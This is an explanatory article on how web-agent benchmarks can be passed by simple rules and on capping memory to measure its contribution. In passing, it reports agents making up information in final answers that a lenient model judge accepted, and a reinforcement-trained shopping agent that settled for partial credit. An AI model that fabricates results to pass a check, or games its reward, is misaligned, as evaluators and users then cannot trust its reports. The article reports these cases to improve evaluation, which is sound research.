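# Shortcuts in web-agent benchmarks, and limiting memory to measure what it contributes

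## How web agents are tested, and what counts as their memory

A web agent is a program that uses a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, to operate websites for a person. The person types a request (buy these shoes, find out when my order shipped), and the agent searches, clicks and types until it has an answer or has finished the transaction. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a way to judge whether the agent succeeded. Developers also give their agents memory, so that they can use a page they saw earlier or a lesson from a previous task, and often cite a higher benchmark score as evidence that the memory helped. But the score supports that conclusion only if the tasks require memory, and simple rules that remember almost nothing can complete many of them.

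### The loop

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the working cycle of such an agent. The software opens a browser and gives the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current page. A script has drawn a numbered box around most links, buttons and text fields in the screenshot, and the model also receives the text of those elements. The model writes a short thought about what to do next, then an action in a fixed format: click a numbered element, type into a box, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, or answer. The software carries out the action, and the cycle repeats with the resulting page until the model answers or reaches the limit of 15 steps. Other agents read the page as text, often as an accessibility tree, a compact outline of the page's elements.

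In symbols, the model M receives at step t the context

c_t = (I, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where I is the request, each o is a page view and each a is an action with the thought that preceded it. The model returns a_t = M(c_t), and the website returns the next view, o_{t+1}.

Formally, then, the agent has access to its entire past at every step. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem in the same way, with each action depending on the request, the current page and the full record of earlier pages and actions. In practice, agents can be given much less. He and colleagues keep every thought and action but only the three most recent page views, because they think a long series of old pages may confuse the model. The baseline agents in *WebArena* saw only the request, the current page and the previous action. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024)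 introduced BrowserGym, a framework for running web agents that supplies only the current view of the page at each step and leaves any memory to the agent's designer. Two agents with the same underlying model can therefore have access to very different amounts of the past on the same benchmark.

Length is one reason for the trimming. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one step. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) analyses recorded runs with a median length of 103,886 tokens, in which the median visit to a single page is 7,261 tokens. A page's underlying code can be far longer. On the business software that Drouin and colleagues used, it ran from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens even after basic cleaning.

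### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks come up often in the argument about memory. For WebShop, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a mock store from 1.18 million Amazon products and collected 12,087 shopping instructions from crowd workers. The agent has to find a matching product, choose options such as size and colour, and buy it. WebArena has 812 tasks on working websites that the researchers host themselves: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing an online store. The tasks include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and asking a forum whether one needs a car in New York. In WorkArena, the agent does 33 kinds of office task, such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering equipment, on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for running a company's internal workflows. Its successor *WorkArena++* (2024) adds two harder levels, on the grounds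 that the original tasks are trivial for people.

The other three use the open web or questions about it. WebVoyager, which shares its name with an agent, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Tasks are rated easy if a human annotator needed up to five steps and hard if the annotator needed eleven or more. In BrowseComp, agents answer questions rather than buy things or fill in forms. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), it has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. Another version, BrowseComp-Plus, replaces live search with a fixed collection of documents so that, as *CAFE* (2026) explains, researchers can compare systems under the same conditions.

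### From a run to a score

The main result is usually the success rate, which is the number of tasks the agent completed divided by the number it attempted. Each task scores one or zero, with no partial credit. An agent that completes 60 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web has a success rate of 20%.

WebArena's scoring program gives each task a one or a zero. If the task calls for an answer, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, looks for key phrases, or uses a language model, which can recognise that "2h58min" and "2:58" are the same walking time. If the task changes something on a site, the program inspects the site. For the question about cars in New York, it checks that the newest post is in the right forum and contains the requested words. The best agent in the original 2023 experiments ran on GPT-4 and completed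 14.41% of the tasks by these criteria, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample.

Live websites change too often for fixed checks of this kind, so people or models judge the runs instead. In a study by He and colleagues, human evaluators saw every screenshot and action from a run and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Xue and colleagues had at least two annotators label each run, with a third to settle disagreements. They also built an automatic judge that agreed with the human verdict about 85% of the time. WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements, but counts it as a success only if it meets all of them.

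### Four places where information can sit

One WebShop instruction is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. An agent might open the product pages for three pairs before it decides.

While the third pair is on the screen, its price and colour options are on the current page, so the agent can use them without any memory.

The first pair's price is no longer on the screen. If the software still sends the model that earlier page, or the model's own thought about it, the price is in the context window and the model only has to find it there. If the software has instead dropped the old page to save room and kept a note, "first pair: 74 dollars, waterproof", in a file or database, the price is in a memory store. The model can't use the note until the software copies it back into the context window, so a store needs one procedure for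 choosing what to save and another for choosing what to retrieve, and either can fail. Both the old page and the note count as within-task memory, since both come from earlier steps of the same task. A store can also outlast the task. If the agent learned during last week's purchase that this shop puts waterproofing on a separate details page, and saved that, it has cross-task memory.

The fourth place is the model itself. The word "waterproof" doesn't appear in the instruction, but Yao and colleagues score this purchase on two hidden attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole". A model that searches for waterproof sneakers has made the connection using what it learned in training.

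Papers differ on what counts as memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts trained knowledge as "internal" memory, alongside "external" memory in files and databases. That classification is reasonable, but for measurement it is better to keep the two apart. An experimenter can empty a store or shorten a history between runs, but has no comparably simple way to remove trained knowledge from the model.

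*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable way to separate memory from the current page, in tests that include WebShop. Every agent it compares receives the request, the current page and the outcome of its previous action, and the token limit applies only to stored history. The outcome of the previous action is itself information about the past, so an agent with a limit of zero would still know what had just happened.

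A long task does not necessarily require much memory. Some WorkArena forms have as many as 26 fields and take many steps to complete, but the request states every value the agent has to enter and remains visible to the model throughout. An agent could complete the whole form while remembering almost nothing, by consulting the request and checking which fields are still empty. The step counts used to grade Online-Mind2Web tasks are also a limited guide to memory, because they measure how much there is to do rather than how far apart in the task a fact and its use are.

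### What a success rate leaves out

Three agents could buy the same suitable sneakers in different ways. One could compare several pairs while keeping track of the prices. Another could forget the first price and reopen the page to check it. A third could paste the instruction into the search box and buy the first result, which is close to a rule that Yao and colleagues ran as a baseline. All three would get a score of 1, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

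Zhou and colleagues chose to check results because a task usually has several valid solutions, and comparing the agent's clicks with a model sequence would penalise good ones. He and colleagues also count a task as complete whether or not the steps were optimal, even though their evaluators could see the whole route. This is the right policy for someone who just wants sneakers. Huang and colleagues state the general principle that the same task should yield the same completion signal even when agents take different routes. The signal alone therefore cannot show whether an agent used its memory.

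An agent that had a memory store and succeeded may not have succeeded because of the store. Guo and colleagues replayed decisions from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, with and without a single stored item. In 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons, the item made no measurable difference to the agent's behaviour. This does not mean that 86.9% of memory is useless, because ALFWorld is not a website, and removing one item can have no effect if another contains the same fact.

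Yang, Zhou and colleagues briefly raise the problem in *Graph-based Agent Memory* (February 2026), a survey of how agents store and retrieve information. In a paragraph on web benchmarks, they write that these tasks rely heavily on memory, since an agent often has to keep track of page states to avoid repeating itself, and that excessive tool calls (actions such as searches and clicks) can be expensive. They add that simple heuristics are sometimes enough for success, and that isolating the effect of memory therefore requires "controlled settings such as limiting memory capacity". The proposal is based on that sentence. They do not specify which heuristics they mean, how tight the limit should be or what change in the score would count as evidence, and they run no experiment.

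Others describe the same benchmarks differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), also a survey, presents WebShop and WebArena as tests of how agents use memory to stay consistent over long tasks. Huang and colleagues place WebShop and WorkArena among the simple environments that "substantially under-specify the memory demands" of real work. These descriptions can be reconciled, since a shopping task gives an agent many chances to use memory but may still be possible to finish without using it.

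An obvious way to measure what memory contributes is to run the agent with and without it and compare the scores. Elsewhere in their survey, Yang and colleagues recommend such ablation tests, which remove one component to see what changes. The comparison is a sensible start, but a memory module often adds model calls and text besides the memories themselves. If the score falls without the module, the agent may have needed the stored information or only the extra computation. If the score doesn't change, the memory may be poor, or the tasks may not have required it.

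Researchers can respond to this in at least three ways. They can limit memory capacity, as Yang and colleagues suggest, for example to the sneaker-buying agent's last two pages or 500 tokens of notes, and measure how its success rate changes as the limit shrinks. They can also cap the number of tool calls, so that reopening a page instead of remembering it leaves the agent fewer calls for the rest of the task. Or they can leave the memory system as it is and give a plain agent the same number of tokens to use on further searching. If the plain agent does as well, the memory system is no better a use of those tokens than more searching, whatever the benchmark.

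The remaining option is to change the tasks so that the agent sees a fact early on that it needs later to complete the job. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) goes further and removes live tasks from the test, because success on them also depends on planning, tool use and the execution of actions. It instead evaluates memory systems on records of runs that web agents have already made. A system can do well on such a test, but the result doesn't show whether an agent using it would complete a live task, such as buying the right shoes.

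## How agents pass browsing and shopping tasks by simple rules

Researchers have measured several of the simple heuristics that Yang and colleagues left unspecified, starting with WebShop in 2022. These heuristics can work for four reasons. First, a scoring formula can give partial credit for a nearly correct purchase, or a lenient judge can pass an unfinished task. Second, one good search query can lead almost directly to the answer. Third, the model may have learned the answer in training. Fourth, each page of a website may show everything the agent needs to choose its next click. An agent that benefits from any of these can do well while retaining little or no information from earlier steps of the task.

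### Partial credit for the wrong shoes

WebShop has the most explicit scoring of the benchmarks discussed here. Each instruction describes a target product, and the software stores the requirements behind it: a set of attributes U_att, a set of options U_opt such as size or colour, and a price limit u_price. When the agent buys a product with attributes Y_att, options Y_opt and price y_price, Yao and colleagues calculate the reward as

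r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

The numerator counts the requirements that the purchase meets. Its last term is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts all the requirements. The factor r_type is 1 for the right kind of product and falls to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 when the title and category suggest a different kind. Without it, an agent could earn credit by buying butter for someone who wanted plant-based meat, since both may be cruelty-free and come in packs of two. The benchmark's "score" is the average reward multiplied by 100, while its success rate counts only purchases with r = 1.

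The instruction for black-and-blue sneakers has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit of 90 dollars, so the denominator of the reward is 4. If the agent buys a waterproof, soft-soled pair in red for 74 dollars, the reward is (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, or 75 points out of 100. The customer would probably send these shoes back, and the purchase counts as a failure in the success rate.

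The simplest rule that Yao and colleagues ran pastes the whole instruction into the search box, opens the first result and buys it without choosing any options. The rule can't get full marks if the customer asked for a colour, but it can still get credit for the attributes and the price. Yao and colleagues compared it with two trained agents and with people on 500 test instructions. One agent learned by imitating recorded human shopping sessions. The other started from the imitation agent and then trained on the reward by reinforcement learning.

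| Shopper | Score (out of 100) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation agent | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Average crowd worker | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Expert crowd workers | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Experts succeed about six times as often as the rule, but the rule's score is more than half the experts' score and nearly three quarters of the best agent's. A reader who sees only scores could easily overestimate how much of the shopping task an agent has mastered.

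Reinforcement learning also seems to have taught the agent to settle for partial credit. After this training, it visited about half as many pages per task. It did better on attributes, product type and price, but its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. Its overall score rose by 2.5 points, while its success rate stayed roughly the same. Yao and colleagues describe its behaviour as greedier and less exploratory.

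The formula can also be too strict. When Yao and colleagues rescored 100 expert purchases by hand, the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9, because the software had missed synonyms such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". The success rate is still the better measure of what memory contributes, but it understates how well careful shoppers do.

When a language model judges the runs, an agent can get full credit for incomplete work. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final answer along with the screenshots. Xue and colleagues found that agents often made up information in those answers and that the judge often accepted it. With GPT-4o as the model for both judges, WebVoyager's judge matched human verdicts in about 74% of runs, while Xue and colleagues' own judge, which does not use the final answer, matched them in about 84%.

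Developers can also bias the scores they report. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of the agent Browser Use arrived at a reported 89% on WebVoyager. The developers rechecked by hand the runs that their automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, but not the ones it had passed, so their corrections could only raise the score.

### One good search query

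The success of the first-result rule depends heavily on the search engine. WebShop's engine matches keywords. When given the full instruction as a query, it put the target product among the first ten results about a third of the time and left it out of the top 50 more than half the time. Yao and colleagues then tried 100 instructions on the real Amazon site, where the rule succeeded 19% of the time, about twice its rate in the mock store, and the two trained agents succeeded 27% and 25% of the time. On eBay, the rule dropped to 7% and both agents to 21%. A benchmark on live sites may therefore become easier when a company improves its search.

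Another of their experiments separated searching from choosing. A program with access to the hidden requirements tried every product and every combination of options in the results of a single search. When the query was the bare instruction, the program found a fully correct purchase for 85.4% of the instructions. When it was the last query that human experts had written, which followed earlier attempts in about a quarter of cases, the figure was 87.8%. The program isn't a simple rule, since it uses the hidden requirements and may take thousands of steps, but its results show that an agent rarely needed to keep track of failed queries and improve on them. The hard part was recognising an acceptable product, which was usually somewhere in the first five pages of results.

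Xue and colleagues tested WebVoyager with an agent that does little except search Google. It writes a query, clicks on one of the links and checks whether the answer is there, without using any filters, forms or menus on the site itself. They gave it 100 tasks spread across the benchmark's websites and judged the runs by hand. It completed 51%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, and even about 40% would be high for such a limited agent.

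Xue and colleagues attribute this to how the tasks were created. WebVoyager's creators took tasks from an older collection called Mind2Web, modified them, and had a language model generate more from them. The resulting tasks cover only 15 websites, and many require very little navigation. Another reason, according to Akkil and colleagues, is that a WebVoyager task gives the agent a starting page but doesn't require it to stay on that site. For example, one task asks for a vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini and a rating of at least four stars. The agent starts on a recipe site, but if it has trouble there, it can use a search engine to find a lasagna recipe on another site.

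The same search-only agent did much worse on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark that Xue and colleagues built in response. It completed 22% of 100 tasks: nearly half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Full web agents also scored lower on Online-Mind2Web than they reportedly had on WebVoyager. OpenAI had reported 87% for its agent Operator, but human judges gave it 61.3% on the new benchmark. Browser Use dropped from a reported 89% to 30.0%.

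That fall can't all be attributed to the missing shortcut, because the new tasks are also harder, people judged the results instead of a model, and Xue and colleagues told the full agents not to use Google. Still, four of the six agents they tested scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, not far above the search-only agent's score on its sample.

In a 2026 audit of WebVoyager by Akkil and colleagues, two annotators read all 643 tasks, without running an agent on them, and concluded that about 15% made little use of a web agent's abilities. Their examples include the men's 100-metre world record and the release date of a Marvel film, which a model probably knows already and anyone can find with one search. This figure is much lower than the search-only agent's 51% because the annotators counted only questions for which browsing is pointless. The search-only agent could also open a page and read it,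 which was enough for many tasks that appear to require real browsing.

Akkil and colleagues then revised the benchmark. They replaced the easy tasks, wrote the required website into each instruction and counted a task as failed if the agent completed it on another site. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the resulting 535 tasks, ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. The comparison with OpenAI's 87% is at most suggestive, because OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks and hadn't explained how it judged the rest. Other developers also changed the test. One lowered the rating required in a request for a cookie recipe from five stars to 4.5, which spares the agent a long search through the results.

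### Where WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web stand now

Web agents now score close to the maximum on WebVoyager. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports scores of about 85% to 90% for several current agents on the tasks that still work, and newer results are higher. In December 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released MolmoWeb 2, a family of open web agents, and Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) summarises its results. *HyWe* (2026) lists scores on both benchmarks for several OpenAI models.

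| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 95.4% | 70.7% | Ai2, in Le Fil IA |
| MolmoWeb 2, largest version | 94.2% | 75.3% | Ai2, in Le Fil IA |
| GPT-5 | 90.6% | 57.7% | *HyWe* |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 74.7% | *HyWe* |
| o3 | 79.3% | 55.4% | *HyWe* |

Every model in the table does better on WebVoyager than on Online-Mind2Web, as expected if many WebVoyager tasks have shortcuts. GPT-5.5 is 17 points ahead of the older GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web but behind it on WebVoyager. The test conditions may differ between the two, but this suggests that WebVoyager no longer separates strong agents from weaker ones very well.

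The best agents' scores on Online-Mind2Web depend on who does the scoring. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8%, 18 points more than *HyWe* lists for the newer GPT-5.5. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published results, gives 97.0% for Browser Use but warns that its judge differs from OpenAI's. The top score on Princeton's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, is 42.33%, but the newest model there dates from August 2025 and the team has stopped adding more. The benchmark is clearly much easier for current agents than it was in 2025, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the choice of judge and test setup may matter as much as the choice of model.

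I have seen no sign in these results that anyone reran the search-only agent.

A current model would probably write better queries than the one Xue and colleagues used in 2025, so the same rule might now pass more than 51% of WebVoyager tasks.

### Answers the model already knows

Each BrowseComp question gives clues about something obscure that the agent has to name. The hard part is supposed to be the searching. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the search tools. They told each model to check the clues against its own knowledge and commit to a best guess, gave it four attempts at each question, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without searching.

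MiniMax's 44.5% was the highest figure, and other models scored much lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. When Fan and colleagues restored the tools, MiniMax gained 28.5 points and DeepSeek gained 49.4, bringing them to 73.0% and 69.8%. These final scores were nearly equal, but DeepSeek's depended much more on successful searching. The best-of-four rule makes all these numbers higher than a single attempt would, so the 44.5% isn't comparable to an ordinary BrowseComp score.

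Small models get almost nothing from this shortcut. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, without search, answered between 0% and 2% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection. The same models answered 54% to 69% of HotpotQA, an older set of questions that require combining facts. The share of a benchmark's questions that can be answered without search thus depends on the model, and it may grow as models learn more.

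Fan and colleagues argue that a model with broad enough knowledge can work out an answer to a question it has never seen, so the problem goes beyond test questions leaking into the training data. Leaks are a separate problem, and for its own BrowseComp runs, OpenAI blocks websites that contain the benchmark's answers.

The search records are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In more than half of the queries on BrowseComp-Plus, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. Fan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents mostly search to confirm conclusions they have already reached. Some of this could also be ordinary good practice, since a person with a hard question will often form a guess and look it up.

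To address this, Fan and colleagues created LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 new questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the preceding 90 days. The facts come from regularly updated sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities. The team discarded widely reported events, which a model might have picked up anyway, and facts likely to change. They also dropped any question that one of three annotators could solve within 30 minutes.

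Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Fan and colleagues also had people attempt both sets, and they solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, which is good evidence that the new questions aren't harder. The agents' scores could still be lower because the one search service they used covers recent, obscure pages badly, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge.

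The order of the models changed too. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0% but scored 33.9% on the other benchmark, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to second in that group. The two benchmarks still rank models fairly similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order).

Questions like these need regular replacement, because news from early 2026 can be training data for later models. Scores on the original benchmark have continued to rise, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 91.2% for Kimi K3. That score doesn't show how many questions Kimi K3 would have answered without tools.

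### Pages that show everything the agent needs

The imitation agent in WebShop kept no record of what it had done. One of its two components wrote search queries from the instruction alone, and the other rated the available buttons based on the instruction and the current page. The agent bought the right product 29.1% of the time, three times as often as the first-result rule and about half as often as the experts. Yao and colleagues also tried giving it a short history, which didn't help.

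The way the instructions are written makes this possible. A customer asks for sneakers under 90 dollars rather than the cheapest suitable pair, so the agent can check the price on a single product page without comparing it with others. Any product that meets the requirements earns full marks, even if the instruction's author had a different one in mind. The WorkArena forms described earlier are similar because the request supplies the values and the page shows which fields are empty.

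An agent that keeps no record of its steps and always picks the button it rates highest will make the same choice whenever it returns to the same page, so it can end up bouncing between two pages. Yao and colleagues avoided this by having their agent choose at random, favoring the buttons it rated higher, instead of giving it a memory. When they made it always take the top-rated button, its success rate fell from 29.0% to 24.9% and its score from 60.6 to 45.1.

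Scores well above 29.1% were possible, and people did use memory in some of the human sessions. One expert, looking for a hand-painted pillow cover with a ginkgo design, examined several products and then went back to the first. The agent trained by reinforcement learning bought a cover after one search and earned a reward of 0.25.

### What a shortcut implies about memory

If a program that remembers nothing completes a task, the task doesn't require memory, at least on that website and with that scoring method. One success is enough to show this, unless it was a lucky guess. The number of tasks that a simple rule passes is a minimum, because a better rule might pass more.

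An agent that passed those tasks may still have relied on its memory, even though the tasks didn't require it. For example, the agent that compares three pairs of sneakers keeps notes on their prices. Without those notes, it might confuse the pairs and fail by buying the wrong one, even if the first search result would have been fine.

A second experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that agents can fail to use an available shortcut. It concerns retrieved evidence rather than memory, but the logic is the same. They left the search tool working but removed everything that supported the correct answers from the document collection. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right with no documents at all, but only 8.0% with this collection. Across six models, the average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The agents could answer some questions without search, but the unhelpful results led them away from the right answers.

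For the same reason, the 36-point gap between an agent's 87% on WebVoyager and the 51% that a search-only agent can manage isn't an upper limit on what memory contributed. Memory may also have helped the agent with some of the tasks that a search-only agent can pass. And the other tasks don't necessarily need memory, because a search-only agent can also fail when it can't use filters or forms.

Online-Mind2Web illustrates the second of these errors. The search-only agent completed just 3% of the hard tasks, but when Xue and colleagues sorted Operator's failures by type, 57.7% involved filters or sorting and 19.6% involved navigation. Operator often used the wrong number or date range even though the request gave the right one. Those look like mistakes in reading and in using the page. Failed runs were also much longer than successful ones, largely because agents repeated actions, so forgetting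 may have contributed to other failures.

### Benchmarks with weaker evidence of shortcuts

The evidence of shortcuts is strongest for WebVoyager and for BrowseComp with large models. It is weaker for WebArena, partly because many of its tasks require the agent to leave the site in a particular state, for example with a new post in the right forum. An agent can't do that with a Google search or trained knowledge alone. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), 374 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, a revised version, are of this kind. The largest NorthCUA model completed 73.3% of these 374 tasks, so they are feasible for current agents. None of the studies discussed here tested a simple rule on WebArena, however, and an agent might still complete many of the tasks one page at a time.

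*Beyond the Leaderboard* treats WebArena as a case of real progress. Reported success rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. It credits designs that combine a planner, an executor and a memory. Several teams arrived at these designs independently, so the rise is less likely to come from a trick that one team found. But the planner, the memory and the underlying models all changed over the same period, so the rise doesn't show what memory added.

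WebArena's scoring program passes some failed runs and fails some successful ones. Xue and colleagues cite results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 recorded agent runs. Human judges agreed with 79% of the program's passes. But the program gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 a success rate of 30.8%, while the human judges gave it 55.1%, so the program was too strict on balance. For WorkArena, the human judges agreed with every success that the scoring program recorded, so lenient scoring is unlikely to explain high scores there.

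## The case for limiting memory capacity

Suppose a sneaker-buying agent has both its full history and a file of notes. If a researcher deletes the notes, the agent can still read the first pair's price off the old product page, so an ablation test would show no benefit from the notes, however good they were. But if the software drops the old page before the agent compares prices, the notes are the only record of that price, and deleting them should hurt the agent's performance.

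The best reason for the limit that Yang and colleagues suggest is that it helps show what memory contributes. If an agent needs a fact that isn't in the request, on the current page or in the history it can still see, it must get that fact from somewhere else. If an agent with a memory store chooses correctly more often than the same agent without one, the store is the most likely explanation. This reasoning holds only if the agent can't guess the fact, know it from training or go back and look it up again.

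### Recall distance and the threshold

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a procedure in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*. They work in reinforcement learning, mostly with games and mazes. Their agents are far smaller than language models and start with no knowledge of the world.

The procedure uses two quantities. The first is the context length K, the number of steps that the agent's model can process at once. K is 1 for a simple network that takes in one step at a time, and can be much larger for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

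The other is the recall distance, which Cherepanov and colleagues call the correlation horizon. Say the agent starts to see something useful at step t_e, the event continues for another Δt steps, and the agent needs the information at step t_r. The recall distance is

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

If the agent sees the information in a single step, Δt is 0. Because of the +1, information on the current page has a distance of 1, and information on the previous page has a distance of 2. A window of K steps reaches back to the event if ξ ≤ K. If the event lasts several steps, ξ is measured from the last one, so a window of exactly ξ steps would include only that last step.

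Cherepanov and colleagues call memory short-term when ξ ≤ K and long-term when ξ > K. The same maze can therefore test short-term memory in one agent and long-term memory in another with a smaller window. Both kinds operate within a single task. Cherepanov and colleagues call whatever an agent carries over from earlier tasks "procedural" memory, and they don't define a recall distance for it. Even a plain fact learned in an earlier task, such as where a shop lists its waterproofing details, would count as procedural memory.

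They call an environment memory-intensive if everything the agent has to recall has a distance greater than 1. Let Ξ be the set of all these distances. Their theorem is that a test with K ≤ min Ξ − 1 tests long-term memory alone. The proof is short. The nearest piece of information is min Ξ steps back, so a window that is at least one step shorter contains none of it. There are three cases:

- If K ≤ min Ξ − 1, everything the agent needs is outside the window.
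- If K is above that threshold but below max Ξ, some of the information is inside the window, and a success may come from either type of memory.
- If K ≥ max Ξ, the window reaches all of it, and the test shows nothing about long-term memory.

The result is close to obvious, as Cherepanov and colleagues more or less admit. It is useful mainly because of the work an experimenter has to do before applying it, which they set out as an algorithm:

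1. List every event together with the later decision that depends on it. If there are no such pairs, the environment can't test memory.
2. Calculate ξ for each pair. The threshold is the smallest value minus one.
3. To test long-term memory, set K at or below the threshold, and make sure that the agent's memory mechanism reaches back far enough. To test short-term memory, set K above the threshold.
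4. Run the experiment and analyse the results.

They write the reach of a memory mechanism as K_eff = μ(K), so the full condition for a long-term test is K ≤ min Ξ − 1 < ξ ≤ K_eff. An agent with no memory mechanism has K_eff = K and can't meet this condition, so it should do no better than chance, which makes it a good baseline.

Their simplest example is a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor of length L and has to make the correct turn at the end. The cue and the turn are the only pair, with ξ = L + 1, so any window of L steps or fewer tests long-term memory. With a window of L + 1 steps, the cue is still in the window when the agent reaches the junction.

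### How short corridors hide a failure

In a related maze called Minigrid-Memory, the agent looks at an object in a small room, walks down a corridor and turns towards the matching object at the far end. It sees only a three-by-three patch of the grid at a time. Cherepanov and colleagues tested SAC-GPT-2, a transformer agent with no memory beyond its window, in two versions of this maze. In one, the corridor length was always 21, so ξ was 22. In the other, the length varied and ξ ranged from 7 to 22. They tried windows of 22 and 14 steps, trained the agent three times for each experiment and used 100 random seeds for validation.

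When the corridor length varied, the agent had a high success rate with both windows, but when the length was fixed, it failed with the 14-step window. A researcher who ran only the variable-length version could easily conclude that the agent had long-term memory, since it handled distances of up to 22 with a 14-step window.

The varied version hides the problem because its success rate averages easy and hard distances. Suppose all sixteen distances from 7 to 22 were equally common. The eight from 7 to 14 fit inside the window, so the agent could solve those mazes without long-term memory. It could guess in the other eight and be right about half the time, because there are only two ways to turn. Its success rate would be about 75%, even though it had lost track of the object in every long corridor.

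Holding the distance constant solves this. An experimenter could also let the distance vary and report the success rate separately for each distance. An agent that relies entirely on a 14-step window should drop to chance at a distance of 15. The second approach is easier to use on websites, where nobody can hold the distance constant.

Cherepanov and colleagues found the same pattern with two other transformer agents in three environments. Performance was high when ξ was within K and dropped sharply when ξ exceeded K.

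In the T-shaped maze, they also compared a Decision Transformer, which reads a fixed window, with an agent that used an LSTM, a network that processes one step at a time but carries a compact internal state forward. Only the LSTM agent could handle corridors much longer than those it had trained on. But when both agents trained on corridors of length 300, the Decision Transformer scored 100% and the LSTM agent 87%. At training lengths of 600 and 900, the LSTM agent's score collapsed, while the Decision Transformer's stayed high.

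Cherepanov and colleagues consider the Decision Transformer's high scores misleading because the model has no long-term memory and achieved them with a long context window. They are right about memory, but anyone who only wanted to get through a long maze would still choose the Decision Transformer. A capacity limit can identify which mechanism an agent relies on, but a different mechanism may do the job better.

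### Three prices and a five-step window

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a typical memory failure in web agents as an inability to retain and compare evidence about several items across steps. Shopping is an obvious case. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest of three suitable pairs of sneakers. It opens their product pages at steps 3, 6 and 9, reads about delivery and returns at steps 10 to 13, and chooses a pair at step 14. It sees each price in a single step, so the recall distances are

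14 − 3 + 1 = 12, 14 − 6 + 1 = 9, and 14 − 9 + 1 = 6.

The smallest distance is 6, so the threshold is 5.

| Window K | Prices visible at step 14 |
|---|---|
| 5 steps or fewer | None |
| 6 to 8 steps | Third pair |
| 9 to 11 steps | Second and third pairs |
| 12 steps or more | All three |

With a window of 5, an agent that reliably picks the cheapest pair on this route must have retained some information about the prices. With a window of 8, picking the cheapest pair is weaker evidence of memory. If the third pair costs 49 dollars and similar shoes usually cost about 80, a language model might correctly guess that it is the cheapest without remembering the other two.

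The agent doesn't have to remember much. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines the minimum as log₂ N bits, where N is the number of groups of possible histories that call for different behaviour from then on. By step 14, if we ignore ties, there are three such groups, one for each pair that could be cheapest. The agent therefore needs log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and can forget the prices. Earlier in the task it needs a little more, but one note such as "cheapest so far: first pair, 74 dollars" is enough throughout. If the customer might ask afterwards what each pair cost, the agent has to keep all three prices.

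An agent can also succeed with a five-step window while storing nothing. Many shops list prices on the results page and let customers sort by them. An agent that always searches, sorts from low to high and buys the first listed pair will be right whenever the cheapest result is also suitable. The distances of 12, 9 and 6 don't apply to this agent because they assume a route that opens the three product pages, and it never opens them.

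The experimenter can detect this with a no-memory baseline, which is the same agent with the same five-step window but an empty store. If the baseline picks the right pair just as often, the store did not improve the agent's accuracy. Running the sorting rule as a separate program is also worthwhile, because the baseline agent may not use it.

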